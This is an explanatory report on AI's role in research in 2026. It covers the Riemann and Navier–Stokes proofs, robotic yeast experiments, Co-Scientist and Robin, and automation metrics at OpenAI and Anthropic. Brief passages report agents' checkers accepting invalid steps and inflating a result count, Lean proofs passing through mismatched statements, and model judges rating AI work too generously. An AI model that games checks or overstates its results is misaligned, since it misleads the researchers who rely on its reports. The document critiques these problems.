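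Outside mathematicians repeated parts of this. Eisenstadt and Metz report in *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis* that Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran the check on his own computer and had seen at least three others do so. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* also reports a replication by Michael Rubinstein at the University of Waterloo, who found no errors. Anyone with enough computing power can run the checks, so it matters little that Anthropic had floated on the stock market that same week, though that would be a good reason to distrust an ordinary company announcement.

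Claude's share of the work is less certain, since only Alpöge has described it. He worked with an internal version of the model for about six weeks. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, he chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then "far outpaced me", he said, and supplied key steps, including the length of a crucial chain of transformations. He admitted that he was not yet expert in the parts Claude had worked out and that his summary of them "might make zero sense".

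That arrangement falls somewhere between task assistance and full delegation. Alpöge directed the research much more closely than the staff member in August had. But someone directing a task assistant checks each of its steps, and Alpöge could not have done that for the later parts of the proof, which Lean checked for him.

Few people expected the proof so soon. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* notes that Tao had recently speculated about an AI-assisted proof in 2050, and that superforecasters interviewed by the Forecasting Research Institute had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year. The same article mentions a rival 900-page draft by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who used no AI and had shown it to other mathematicians months earlier. Mathematicians are still working through the draft,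 but if it is right, at least one person was about to reach the same result unaided.

Recognition of the proof will take longer than its verification. In early December, IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that the Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to give Alpöge the $1 million prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, said the rules date from "a pre-AI era". They require publication, a two-year wait and general acceptance by mathematicians. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard was "super excited" by the proof but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that it came from AI, and pointed out that no human yet fully understands it.

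Maynard's complaint concerns what mathematicians want from a proof. Hardly anyone doubted the hypothesis, but mathematicians hoped that proving it would require new ideas they could use elsewhere. The code is so long and rough that nobody can yet say whether it contains any such ideas.

### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases flow. For a fluid of constant density they are

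∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f,  ∇·u = 0

where u is the fluid's velocity at each point, p its pressure, ν its viscosity and f any outside force. Mathematicians have long wanted to know whether a smooth flow always stays smooth. The alternative is a singularity, or blow-up, in which some quantity becomes infinite after a finite time and the equations stop describing the flow.

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that blow-up can happen in three dimensions when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that about ten thousand agents running an internal model produced the proof in 88 hours, and that formalising it and checking it in Lean took another 17 hours. The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens, about 4,000 times as many as in Anthropic's zeta run. An outside estimate put the cost to a customer at several million to about ten million dollars, and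 included a guess that OpenAI itself had spent closer to one million on computing.

OpenAI chose the problem. *AI kraakt 372 wiskundeproblemen* (Welingelichte Kringen, 2026), which draws on an analysis by the mathematician Neil Saunders, describes a swarm of AI agents that each worked on a small piece of it, with almost no human involvement.

The main weakness of the result is its use of an outside force, f, which whoever constructs the proof can design to push the fluid towards breakdown. In the version most mathematicians have in mind, f is zero and the fluid has to break down by itself. The Clay institute's problem has several versions, including some with a force, so the proof may qualify for the prize. Howlett calls this a controversial loophole in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* OpenAI said it would not claim the prize. On 11 September the institute said the problem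 "has apparently been settled" and that it would take its time over the formal evaluation.

In late September, mathematicians had not finished reviewing OpenAI's 166-page report or confirmed that the Lean statement matched the claim. The first two outside papers on the construction assumed it was correct and examined what it depends on. In November, journalists still disagreed about whether OpenAI had solved the problem. Understanding AI credits OpenAI with solving it, while the Hindustan Times counts the Poincaré conjecture as the only one of the seven Millennium problems solved before that month.

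On the day Alpöge announced his Riemann proof, he and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University also posted a 79-page paper claiming blow-up without outside force. If it is right, it settles the question that OpenAI's result left open. The proof is much less secure than the Riemann proof because it depends on a numerical certificate, a file of calculations for others to check, which the two had not yet released.

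### Who deserves the credit

Others worked on forced blow-up before OpenAI's agents did. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already shown how to produce it in fluids with a rough force. Buckmaster and Alpöge spent about a year working to extend that approach to smooth forces, with help from Claude and from OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. In August they succeeded for two related systems, including the three-dimensional Euler equations, the case with no viscosity (ν = 0).

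Tao (2026) explains in a post that the construction starts from an existing solution and adds a small, rapidly varying wave in one place. The slower part of the flow amplifies this wave exponentially until the wave dominates, just before blow-up, and the next wave builds on it. Tao wrote that the arguments contained significant AI input, and that Buckmaster and Alpöge had been reworking them for weeks but had to publish far earlier than planned.

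They posted the work a day before OpenAI's announcement. Buckmaster says OpenAI began its run after word of their progress had reached the company. OpenAI says its investigation ruled out any influence from his Codex prompts. Both statements could be true, because OpenAI could have heard about the progress without anyone there reading his prompts. Alpöge works for OpenAI's main competitor, although the collaboration was a personal one. Gusev and Bernal Neira concluded that they could not determine who did what.

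The dispute matters for judging the agents' role because knowing that a famous problem has become solvable, and roughly by which route, is a large part of research judgement. The agents did not act as an independent researcher under either account. If OpenAI chose the forced version because others were close to solving it, human mathematicians made that judgement. If OpenAI did not know this, its own staff still chose the problem.

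On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, published a declaration against AI companies' use of mathematical problems as a benchmark. They argued that producing true-or-false verdicts ever faster could destroy the conditions in which new ideas develop. Tao compared the companies to a guest who dumps raw carcasses on the table and announces that the food problem is solved. By late November, according to Welingelichte Kringen, about 8,000 mathematicians had signed the declaration, and more than 1,000 people had joined a new Association for Human Mathematics, whose members pledge to do research without AI.

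The declaration says that a mathematician's job includes explaining results and connecting them to other work. By that standard, a system that delivers 17 million lines of unexplained code has done only part of the job, even if its proofs are correct. Gusev and Bernal Neira share the worry about rushed announcements but doubt that restraint by the companies would help much, because anyone with access to the models can now try them on a famous problem. OpenAI has since set up an advisory group of mathematicians, hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study.

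### Results in bulk

In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI released more than 700 manuscripts by the model behind its Navier–Stokes result. According to Welingelichte Kringen, the manuscripts cover 372 open problems. At least some of them matter to specialists, since the Fields medallist Hugo Duminil-Copin said his area of research had been wiped out.

Many of the manuscripts come with Lean proofs, and according to The Next Web, OpenAI warned that those without them could contain errors. CzechCrunch reports that mathematicians also found problems in some of the Lean proofs, where the formal statement did not match the claim or the proof relied on non-standard assumptions.

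A smaller project shows how many failed attempts a list of successes can omit. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe a partly automated screening of 700 open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The system flagged 212 candidate solutions. Of the 200 that reviewers graded, 63 were correct, but only 13 of those were meaningful. A correct solution can be pointless if, for example, it exploits careless wording in the problem. Most of the 13 were rediscoveries of published solutions.

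About one in fifteen of the graded candidates was worthwhile, and even fewer were new. A second system extracted about 6,500 candidate problems from 51,000 papers and used automated grading to select 77 results. Experts reviewed only fifteen of those, and one later proved to be already known. Newer models would probably do better on both tasks. But Lean would not have caught the rediscoveries, because it doesn't check whether a theorem is new.

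### Forty-five potential papers in a few weeks

Most theoretical research consists of small extensions of earlier work, well short of famous conjectures. Gusev and Bernal Neira, who work on optimisation at Purdue University, tested whether agents could do this ordinary kind of research without being given ideas. Their procedure had three parts:

- They described a scope, which could be as narrow as one topic or as wide as a whole field.
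- They gave the agents literature, software and computers, and permission to get more.
- They told the agents to make original, correct and useful contributions and not to stop. A fresh agent with no memory of the work had to review every result.

Later prompts asked for papers and Lean proofs. The two researchers chose which of the agents' suggested topics to write up but made no scientific corrections. Most runs used GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, and the earliest used GPT-5.6 Sol. Everything ran on one machine through four subscriptions costing a total of $800 a month. At the developers' pay-per-use prices, the first four weeks would have cost more than $15,000, or roughly $330 per potential paper.

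| Area | Potential papers | Of which complete drafts | Example of a claimed result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimisation in which some quantities must be whole numbers | 22 | 14 | Disproof of a published conjecture about simplified versions of such problems |
| Quantum algorithms for optimisation | 15 | 5 | Two faults in a posted analysis of one algorithm |
| Molecular thermodynamics | 4 | 1 | How large a heat bath certain systems need |
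| Transport theory | 2 | 1 | How knowing where defects lie changes the spread of a substance along a surface |
| Aggregation kinetics | 2 | 1 | Bounds for particles that merge and break apart |

The thermodynamics result is typical of the claimed advances. Earlier work had shown that a heat bath on the order of N² was large enough for a system of size N. According to the agents' result, the exact scale for the systems studied is N^(3/2). If N is 10,000, that reduces the scale from 100 million to one million.

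Gusev and Bernal Neira had checked only part of the work and found no major scientific error in that part. They assume at least three working days to review each of the 45 potential papers and 8 further research proposals. That would take one person more than seven months, so review was a bottleneck for the experiment. They had also not yet confirmed that the Lean statements match the claims in the drafts. This is a serious gap, since bad definitions have often let other agents' proofs pass.

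One of the agents' own corrections shows the kind of error that can remain. The agents built a program to produce certified bounds for a standard set of 289 optimisation problems and reported success on 269. A later agent found that the checker accepted invalid steps. After repairs and a new run, the number fell to 203, although the first figure had looked just as trustworthy. None of the rejected bounds was found to be false, and the agents found the fault before any person had looked at the work.

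These runs come closer to independent research than either of the famous proofs, because the agents chose their own problems. This also made the task easier in one respect, since an agent that can pick any problem in a field can drop the hard ones and keep whatever it solves. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested could not do this because they were given two fixed questions. Whether the choices show research judgement depends on whether specialists find the 45 results valuable, and specialists have not yet reviewed most of them.

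### Failure rates and other fields

A list of solved problems doesn't show how often a system fails. OpenAI's 372 problems would be much stronger evidence if the model had attempted 400 than if it had attempted 40,000. The zeta result is hard to judge for the same reason, since companies are more likely to announce successful runs than failed ones. A better test would fix a list of open problems in advance, record every attempt and have specialists grade all the results. The Erdős screening came closest to this, and its numbers were by far the least impressive.

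A low success rate matters less in mathematics than elsewhere because rejecting a bad candidate is cheap. Suppose one candidate in fifty is right. If each check costs $10, a correct result costs $500 in checking, but if each check is a $1 million experiment, it costs $50 million. At that price, most laboratories would rather rely on a person with better judgement about what to try. The successes in mathematics could therefore have come from a system that guesses badly but very often, which would be of little use in medicine.

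Formal checking, which makes proofs easy to verify, may spread from mathematics to some neighbouring fields. Researchers have written two standard theories of how gases bind to surfaces in Lean, with every assumption explicit, and others are building a Lean library for high-energy physics. Formal checking can also repair older theory. Physicists had used the generalised quantum Stein's lemma for thirteen years before someone found a gap in its proof. When researchers formalised a new proof in Lean, they found further small imprecisions.

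In these fields, though, Lean can only show that a conclusion follows from the assumptions. Experiments are needed to test whether a real surface behaves as the theory assumes. When Gusev and Bernal Neira tried their procedure on catalysis, the study of substances that speed up chemical reactions, the agents screened more than thirty directions and proposed eight experimental programmes, but nobody has yet run any of the experiments.

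## Results credited to AI in laboratory science

A laboratory experiment takes hours to months, uses up materials, and can give a misleading answer even when done properly. AI systems therefore get far fewer attempts at a problem in laboratory science than in mathematics, and learn less from each one. Laboratory experiments have still confirmed some ideas proposed by AI. In a few cases, software ran most of the research cycle and robots did the bench work. More often, an AI system proposed an idea and people tested it.

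### How a closed-loop laboratory works

The simplest closed loops are designed to improve a single number. Gusev and Bernal Neira mention a mobile robotic chemist that ran 688 experiments in eight days and improved a photocatalyst (a substance that uses light to drive a reaction) sixfold. King distinguishes this kind of search from the aim of his robot scientist Adam, which was to choose between competing explanations.

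A recent study at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden used a closed loop for the second, harder purpose. *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge* (Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues, 2026), which King co-authored, describes a system that investigates how nutrients change the resistance of baker's yeast to harmful chemicals.

The system started from about 60,000 facts in public databases, such as which mutant strains tolerate which chemicals. A program searched these facts and found 735 logical rules that described groups of strains. One rule picked out strains that cope badly with lithium.

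The system then compared the rules with existing measurements of amino acids in 4,678 strains, each missing one gene. Strains that fitted the lithium rule tended to contain less arginine, which suggested that extra arginine might help yeast withstand lithium. The comparison produced 1,933 such hypotheses, covering 16 amino acids.

Only an experiment could show whether such a link was more than a correlation. The system passed some of the strongest links to agents running GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. One agent explained the hypothesis and drafted several plans, a second picked the best plan, and a third turned it into instructions for the machines. Each plan included a control, an amino acid that the data had not linked to the trait.

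Robots filled the plates, grew the yeast for 20 hours and measured its growth. A mass spectrometer then measured the molecules inside the cells. Software estimated whether the nutrient and the chemical together had a different effect than their separate effects would predict, and stored the result.

The system used results from one experiment to choose another. After an unexpected result with formic acid, it looked for molecules whose levels predicted how well the treated yeast grew. It chose aminoadipate for the next test because this was the highest-ranked molecule the laboratory had in stock.

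### What the yeast experiments found

The robots tested seven hypotheses about five amino acids, then the follow-up hypothesis about aminoadipate. The system rejected a ninth hypothesis without a new experiment because its database already contained the relevant data.

| Prediction | Result | Specific to that nutrient? |
|---|---|---|
| Arginine lowers resistance to caffeine | As predicted | Yes |
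| Glutamate lowers resistance to spermine | As predicted | Yes |
| Glutamate lowers resistance to formic acid | Opposite effect | No |
| Glutamine raises resistance to acetic acid | Opposite effect | No |
| Lysine lowers resistance to concentrated sugar | Opposite effect | Yes |
| Arginine raises resistance to lithium | No clear effect | No |
| Proline raises resistance to lactic acid | No clear effect | No |
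| Aminoadipate raises resistance to formic acid (follow-up) | As predicted, partly | Yes |
| Proline lowers resistance to formic acid (existing data) | No clear effect | No |

Three of the nine predictions correctly identified an effect that was specific to the nutrient. The hypotheses also assumed that the added nutrient would build up inside the cells, and only the prediction about arginine and caffeine was right in every respect. In the spermine experiment, glutamate did not build up, so the cells may have converted it into something else that caused the effect.

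The aminoadipate result is weaker than it sounds, because aminoadipate and formic acid are both highly toxic to yeast. If each nearly stops growth by itself, the two together cannot do twice the damage, which can look like protection. Brunnsåker and colleagues acknowledge that such saturation may have affected the result.

In all seven of the first experiments, the control amino acid also had a statistically significant effect, although the system had chosen it because the data showed no link. Yeast under stress apparently responds to many added nutrients, so an effect is little evidence that the reasoning behind the experiment was sound. Testing randomly chosen pairs would show how much the 60,000 facts and the logical rules had helped.

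People prepared stock solutions and reference samples, moved some plates, carried files between unconnected machines, and checked every plan for safety. Brunnsåker and colleagues say the system needs no intellectual input beyond a definition of its scope and limits. But that definition settled a lot, including the organism, the databases and the form a hypothesis could take, so the system is at level 3 on King's scale, the more limited form of delegated research.

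The language model, GPT-4o, contributed fairly little. Simple rules could have replaced it in some steps, and it tended to confuse the direction of an effect when a hypothesis combined several conditions. GPT-4o is far behind the models of late 2026, so the study shows that the loop can work but not how well a current model would run it.

Systems that close the loop from hypothesis to result and back are still rare. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) counts nine, seven of which get their feedback from software. Only one, a materials program called CAMEO, had been externally validated by physical experiments. CAMEO dates from 2020 and uses no language model.

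### Co-Scientist and the borrowed tails

Google's Co-Scientist proposes hypotheses, and people run the experiments. It is built on Gemini 2.0 and has separate agents that generate, criticise, rank and refine ideas. It ranks hypotheses through a tournament of simulated debates and uses the reasons for wins and losses to improve the next round.

Its best-known test concerned a family of mobile DNA elements that carry antibiotic resistance between bacteria. They travel in virus-like shells but need the tail of a phage, a virus that infects bacteria, to get into a new cell. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London wanted to know how the same elements had spread to so many species. According to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines*, the team took most of a decade to find that the elements can use tails from different phages, which lets them enter different hosts.

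In 2024, before the team had published this answer, Penadés gave Co-Scientist the question. Within two days it returned five ranked explanations, and the top one matched the team's finding.

In *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer*, Gottweis, Penades and colleagues (2025) gave an AI system a question that the laboratory had already answered but not published. They chose it because a new hypothesis from the system could take decades to validate, whereas they could compare its response with the unpublished answer immediately. Kirgis and colleagues later used unpublished machine-learning papers in much the same way.

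It is less clear how much of the answer the system already had. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, Google's main paper on the system, describes the background information as minimal. But the system had received a 2023 paper by the same team, which showed that these elements take phage tails. At the time, the researchers thought an element could only take tails from a phage infecting the same cell. They later discovered that it could also pick up loose tails outside the cell. Penadés has said that the pieces of the answer had all been published separately, and that the system put them together.

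Combining pieces of published work is still useful, especially when a shared assumption has kept experts from seeing the combination. The system may have succeeded partly because it overlooked the limit that had held the researchers back. If so, it would be good at making suggestions but might not be good at evaluating them.

Comparing two days with ten years also exaggerates the time saved, because the team's ten years included the experiments that showed the answer was true, and Co-Scientist did none of these. According to Imperial College London's *Google’s AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers*, the team built the question around its own recent laboratory work, so people had also decided what needed explaining. If the team had received the five explanations at the start, it would still have had to test them, though it might have tried the right one first.

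Co-Scientist has also made proposals whose outcomes nobody knew in advance. According to a Nature Asia press release, these included drug candidates and combinations for acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Several of the candidates were existing drugs for other diseases, and Google's team reported that some of them reduced the survival of leukaemia cells in laboratory dishes. These experiments tested a new idea, but many compounds that kill cancer cells in a dish fail in patients.

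In these cases, people set the question and checked the answer, and the system carried out one phase of the project. It therefore acted as a task assistant, though a more creative one than a program that only searches the literature. Google DeepMind (2026) began offering the system to individual researchers in May, which should produce cases its developers did not select.

### Robin and a drug for eye disease

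Robin, an AI system from the research organisation FutureHouse, combines agents that search the literature with agents that analyse data. *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026) notes that laboratory results can directly change Robin's later hypotheses.

FutureHouse used an AI system, Robin, to look for a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin proposed helping a layer of cells behind the retina to clear away debris, and suggested drugs that might do this. People tested the drugs on cultured cells. Robin analysed the results and proposed more experiments, which led to ripasudil, a drug that doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma.

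The literature already described both the drug and the role of debris in the disease. Robin connected the two, and FutureHouse claimed that nobody had previously proposed ripasudil for this disease. Laboratory experiments confirmed that the drug increased debris clearance in cultured cells. It would take a clinical trial to find out whether the drug protects patients' sight.

Robin came closer to delegated research than Co-Scientist did in the Penadés test, because Robin's analysis of the results of one experiment shaped the next. People still did the lab work.

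### The enzyme dispute

On 23 September 2026, Reuters reported that Anthropic credited Claude with helping to discover a new enzyme system. A research group in Copenhagen objected. According to The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, the group says it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude.

If the group is right, the enzymes may still be real and important, but Claude's share of the discovery could be much smaller than the announcement suggested. Penadés could say which of his papers Co-Scientist had received. In the enzyme case, outsiders would need to know exactly what Claude was told and when.

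A dated record of every prompt and answer would help show whether a system found something itself or repeated a researcher's unpublished idea. The Chalmers system already stores all its exchanges with the language model in the same database as the experimental results. Even a full record would leave out anything the model had learned in training, and few companies or laboratories may want to publish their conversations. Until they do, it will be hard to tell which happened.

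### A randomised trial with novices

Success stories can't show how much AI helps with laboratory work on average. Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this in a randomised trial with 153 novices. Some could use mid-2025 language models, and the rest had only the internet. The core sequence of laboratory tasks was completed by 5.2% of the group with AI and 6.6% of the other group, a difference that was not statistically significant.

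The result is a reason not to assume that a model that scores well on biology questions will make a beginner competent at the bench. But so few people finished that the trial could have detected only a very large effect on completion. If the groups were about equal in size, the percentages correspond to about four people in one group and five in the other. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the 6.6% rate, the trial would have needed about 320 people in each group, about four times as many as it had.

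The trial also has little bearing on trained scientists. A novice may fail because of clumsy handling that no written advice can correct, whereas an experienced biologist can already do the handling and may want help choosing an experiment or interpreting a strange result, as in the cases above. The models have also changed considerably since mid-2025, and there seems to be no comparable trial with 2026 models.

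### Why experiments are a poor teacher

*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (2026) describes feedback in biomedicine as sparse, delayed and noisy. Each makes it harder to train an agent and to check its work.

The Chalmers system tested fewer than ten of its 1,933 hypotheses. The yeast for each test takes 20 hours to grow, so growing it for all of them one plate at a time would take more than four years. Anthropic's alignment agents tried 1,601 training methods in runs of no more than two days. Reinforcement learning often takes many thousands of tries, and hardly any laboratory can produce results at that rate.

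Noise is a problem even with many experiments. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 ideas, of which 50 are right, and a test passes 80% of the right ideas and 5% of the wrong ones. It will pass 40 right ideas and about 48 wrong ones. A developer who rewarded every pass would reward wrong ideas more often than right ones. Lean's checks of proofs have almost no such noise.

Repeating the test on the 88 ideas that passed would leave about 32 right and two or three wrong. This makes the list much better, but it requires 88 more experiments and loses another eight right ideas. It also works only if the errors are independent. If a contaminated chemical caused a false result, a second test with the same bottle may give the same result.

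A failed experiment can be equally hard to interpret. Glutamate did not make the yeast more sensitive to formic acid, possibly because the hypothesis was wrong. But the glutamate had not built up in the cells, so the experiment did not properly create the conditions the hypothesis was about. An agent could therefore make a mistake either by dropping the idea or by continuing to make excuses for it.

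### What cheaper experiments would change

One way round the problem is to choose a part of biology where tests are quick. *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (2026) describes AI agents working in a closed loop with a laboratory on aptamers, short strands of DNA that fold up and bind to a target molecule. When the researchers screened the strands against several targets, many bound to the wrong ones. The agents traced this to particular sequence patterns in the raw data and switched to other families of shapes, which restored the selectivity. To do this, they had to recognise that an apparent success was a failure, something agents have often got wrong in purely computational research.

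If more laboratories could run such loops cheaply, agents' guesses would not need to be as accurate. If one idea in fifty is right and each experiment costs $1,000, finding a correct idea costs $50,000 on average, and a laboratory might reasonably let an agent try ideas that no scientist would have backed. Cheap experiments would also make it easier to repeat surprising results, and records of the failed ones could help train later models.

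*Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) distinguishes the problem of slow, expensive checks from a deeper one, which is that the value of a new concept becomes clear only after other researchers have built on it. Lower costs and faster robots would help with the first problem. For the second, an agent would still need research judgement, because no experiment available at the time could show that the concept was worth keeping.

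Experiments are also most likely to become cheaper where biology is already easiest to automate, in work with yeast, DNA strands and cells in dishes. A robot can quickly test a thousand compounds on retinal cells, but it can't speed up a patient's disease to show whether one of them works. Forecasts that AI-discovered drugs will reach a quarter of new-drug sales by 2040 also depend on these slower tests in patients.

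## How AI is used in research organisations today

Announced discoveries show AI's best work, so they are a poor guide to how researchers use it day to day. The most detailed records of daily use come from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose researchers use agents that the companies build and can log. Both companies also sell these agents and choose which figures to release. According to *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". Evidence about scientists elsewhere comes from surveys and from the traces AI leaves in papers.

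### OpenAI's "research intern"

In autumn 2025, OpenAI set a goal of having an automated research intern by September 2026. It announced on 6 September that it had one, though Fortune (2026) noted that this was "according to its own metrics". OpenAI uses "research intern" to mean a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. The company sees this as a step towards the automated AI researcher it wants by March 2028.

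The definition doesn't specify a success rate, whereas METR attaches one to each of its time horizons. Under the definition, a system that finishes 20% of three-day tasks "can carry out" such tasks, and so can one that finishes 90%. A researcher might let the second system work unsupervised but would have to monitor the first.

OpenAI's figures for shorter tasks give some idea of how much direction the agents need. Over about six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. Agents completed nearly half without help, which is a lot for a task assistant. But these figures exclude failed tasks, so agents completed a smaller share of all attempted tasks alone. For example, if they succeeded at 60 of every 100 tasks and needed help with 33 of those 60, they completed only 27 of the 100 alone.

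An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded and estimated how long it would have taken a person. OpenAI excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain. This probably removed a good deal of exploratory research, where it may take weeks to find out whether the work was useful, and kept tasks such as repairing a program, where success is easy to check. The count also gives a one-line clarification the same weight as redirecting an agent that has spent hours on the wrong approach.

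### The work OpenAI's agents do

OpenAI sorted its agents' output into Epoch AI's six phases of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. It measured the output in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. In January 2026, code for research and infrastructure was the largest category. By August, output had grown in every phase, notably in technical help and in monitoring experiments. High-level planning still made up a minimal share of the total.

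Counting tokens understates planning, because a decision to drop a line of research fits in one sentence, while the program that tests it may run to thousands of lines. But OpenAI also reports that people still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue, so the counting method doesn't fully explain planning's small share.

The clearest sign that agents are taking over work from people is in technical support. Several teams at OpenAI held office hours for colleagues whose experiments had broken, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding them. Researchers also posted fewer requests in one of the main internal help channels, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that picked up the questions. Agents evidently do this work well enough that researchers ask colleagues for help less often.

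In August, the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI was also the highest since the company began tracking it in January 2025. OpenAI's computing power grew considerably over the same period, so the increase can't be attributed to agents alone.

### Why agent-workdays are not researchers

By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays, each equal to eight hours of agent running time, for every human workday. Before June, the agents' total running time had been lower than people's total working time. Jungco (2026) observes in *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* that the number may sound like three additional researchers for each human one.

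AI agents' running time measures how much they are used, and it can rise without more research getting done. A researcher who sets four agents on the same fault and keeps the best repair has used four agents' time for one repair. An agent that watches an experiment for 16 hours overnight adds two workdays of agent time, although a person might have just looked at the results in the morning. Running time can also understate what agents do, since an agent may finish in ten minutes what would take a person all day.

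Suppose 100 researchers use 310 agent-workdays in one day. Perhaps 100 of these go on failed attempts and another 100 on checks that nobody would have paid a person to do. The remaining 110 produce work that would have taken people 40 person-days. If the researchers spend 20 person-days directing the agents and checking the results, the net gain is 20 person-days, or a day's work from a fifth of the staff. Under different assumptions, the gain could be several times larger or disappear, while the ratio of agent-workdays to researchers would still be 3.1.

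Usage also varies widely around the average. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure. The median researcher used more than $600 of model time a day at OpenAI's customer prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000 each. A few people running large groups of agents could therefore account for much of the total.

### Anthropic's automation index

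Anthropic has tried to measure how much of the work its model does. The company's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, introduced an index based on Epoch AI's 0-to-5 scale of automation. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that at level 3, AI "collaborates" by doing large parts of the work under close human direction. At level 4 it "leads", and a person only supervises.

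IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic produced the ratings:

- It sampled internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026, and drew up a list of about 15,000 tasks in model development.
- It grouped these into a hierarchy of 542 categories, of which 378 are at the most detailed level.
- Claude investigated how staff carried out the tasks and how much of the work AI did.
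- A separate Claude model, acting as judge, assigned the automation levels.

By this measure, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above. Claude was not fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured.

These figures leave roughly two thirds of the work at level 3, so humans still closely directed most of it. The rise since February is striking, but a scale with a few broad steps can exaggerate a change. If many tasks were just below level 4 in February, a moderate improvement in the model could have moved many of them to level 4 within a few months.

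A bigger weakness is that Anthropic's own models made the ratings. In other settings, models have rated AI work too generously, and a separate judge from the same family may make the same mistakes as the first. It would help if outside researchers rated a random sample of the same tasks. Anthropic plans to bring in independent evaluators to monitor these metrics, among other duties.

The index rates tasks, and a project may contain dozens of them, so even accurate ratings would not show that Claude leads a quarter of Anthropic's research projects. For example, a researcher might decide what to evaluate and whether to believe the answer, while Claude writes the evaluation program and summarises the results. Claude might then lead half the tasks in a project that a person directs throughout.

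### Later findings from Anthropic

In October, Anthropic's economists reported that by August, interactive agents worked six hours for every hour worked by employees (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026, *How employment is changing at Anthropic*). OpenAI's ratio covers only its research organisation, and the two companies may count agent time differently, so the figures don't show that Anthropic is twice as automated as OpenAI.

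Wilmers and colleagues found that Anthropic produced more code per person as agents spread, and that the same employees' output rose after they adopted new AI tools. Because the second finding follows the same people over time, it can't be explained by the most productive employees being the first to use agents. But people may have adopted the tools when they had a lot of suitable work to do.

The agents soon produced more than people could read. Even non-technical employees would have needed half the working week to read everything their agents wrote. Staff responded by building tools to summarise and monitor the agents' work, which the economists call "meta-work". Junior technical positions also made up a smaller share of Anthropic's hiring, and hiring managers put more weight on autonomy and judgement and less on technical knowledge. These hiring changes are consistent with more people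 directing agents and fewer writing code themselves, but they could also have other causes, especially at a company growing this quickly.

METR's investigation in the autumn is the closest thing to an outside check. METR found that people still directed the research, which broadly agrees with the index, where close collaboration is common and full autonomy is absent. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR also saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

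METR also collected the company's informal staff polls, in which employees estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. That is far above the 1.9-fold acceleration in the company's benchmark scores. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because employees put little effort into their answers, and because a faster individual doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examined an earlier Anthropic report, had already cited METR's research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys.

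The benchmark figure may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to verify and because progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier comparison period. METR's overall estimate of the speed-up is 1.3 to 3 times. METR also concluded that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

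### What scientists elsewhere report

Most scientists don't have hundreds of dollars a day to spend on AI agents or a staff of engineers to build them, and they use AI for narrower jobs. Cursor's *Elsevier reports*, an article in Eindhoven University of Technology's magazine, summarises a survey of 3,200 researchers around the world by the publisher Elsevier. About 58% used AI, up from 34% a year earlier. The most common use was finding recent research (61%), followed by collecting and summarising literature (51%) and preparing grant applications (41%). For more creative work, such as formulating a research question, respondents preferred to rely on their own expertise.

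In all of these uses, AI acts as a task assistant. About 58% of respondents said AI already saved them time, but in North America and Europe only about a quarter expected it to improve the quality of their research and teaching. Both can be true, since a tool that finds papers faster may not improve the resulting study.

Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, a research group that studies the economics of computing, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and the United Kingdom. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that 46% of the respondents who saved time with AI spent more than a quarter of that time checking its output. A scientist in this group who saves four hours a week has less than three left after checking. That is still a useful gain if the scientist's estimate of four hours is right.

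The other 54% spend less of the saved time on checking, which doesn't necessarily mean they use AI well. Some probably use it for work that is easy to check, such as formatting references or drafting an email, but others may check too little, and the survey result can't distinguish between them. The result also covers only people who save time, so it leaves out anyone for whom checking takes longer than the time AI saves.

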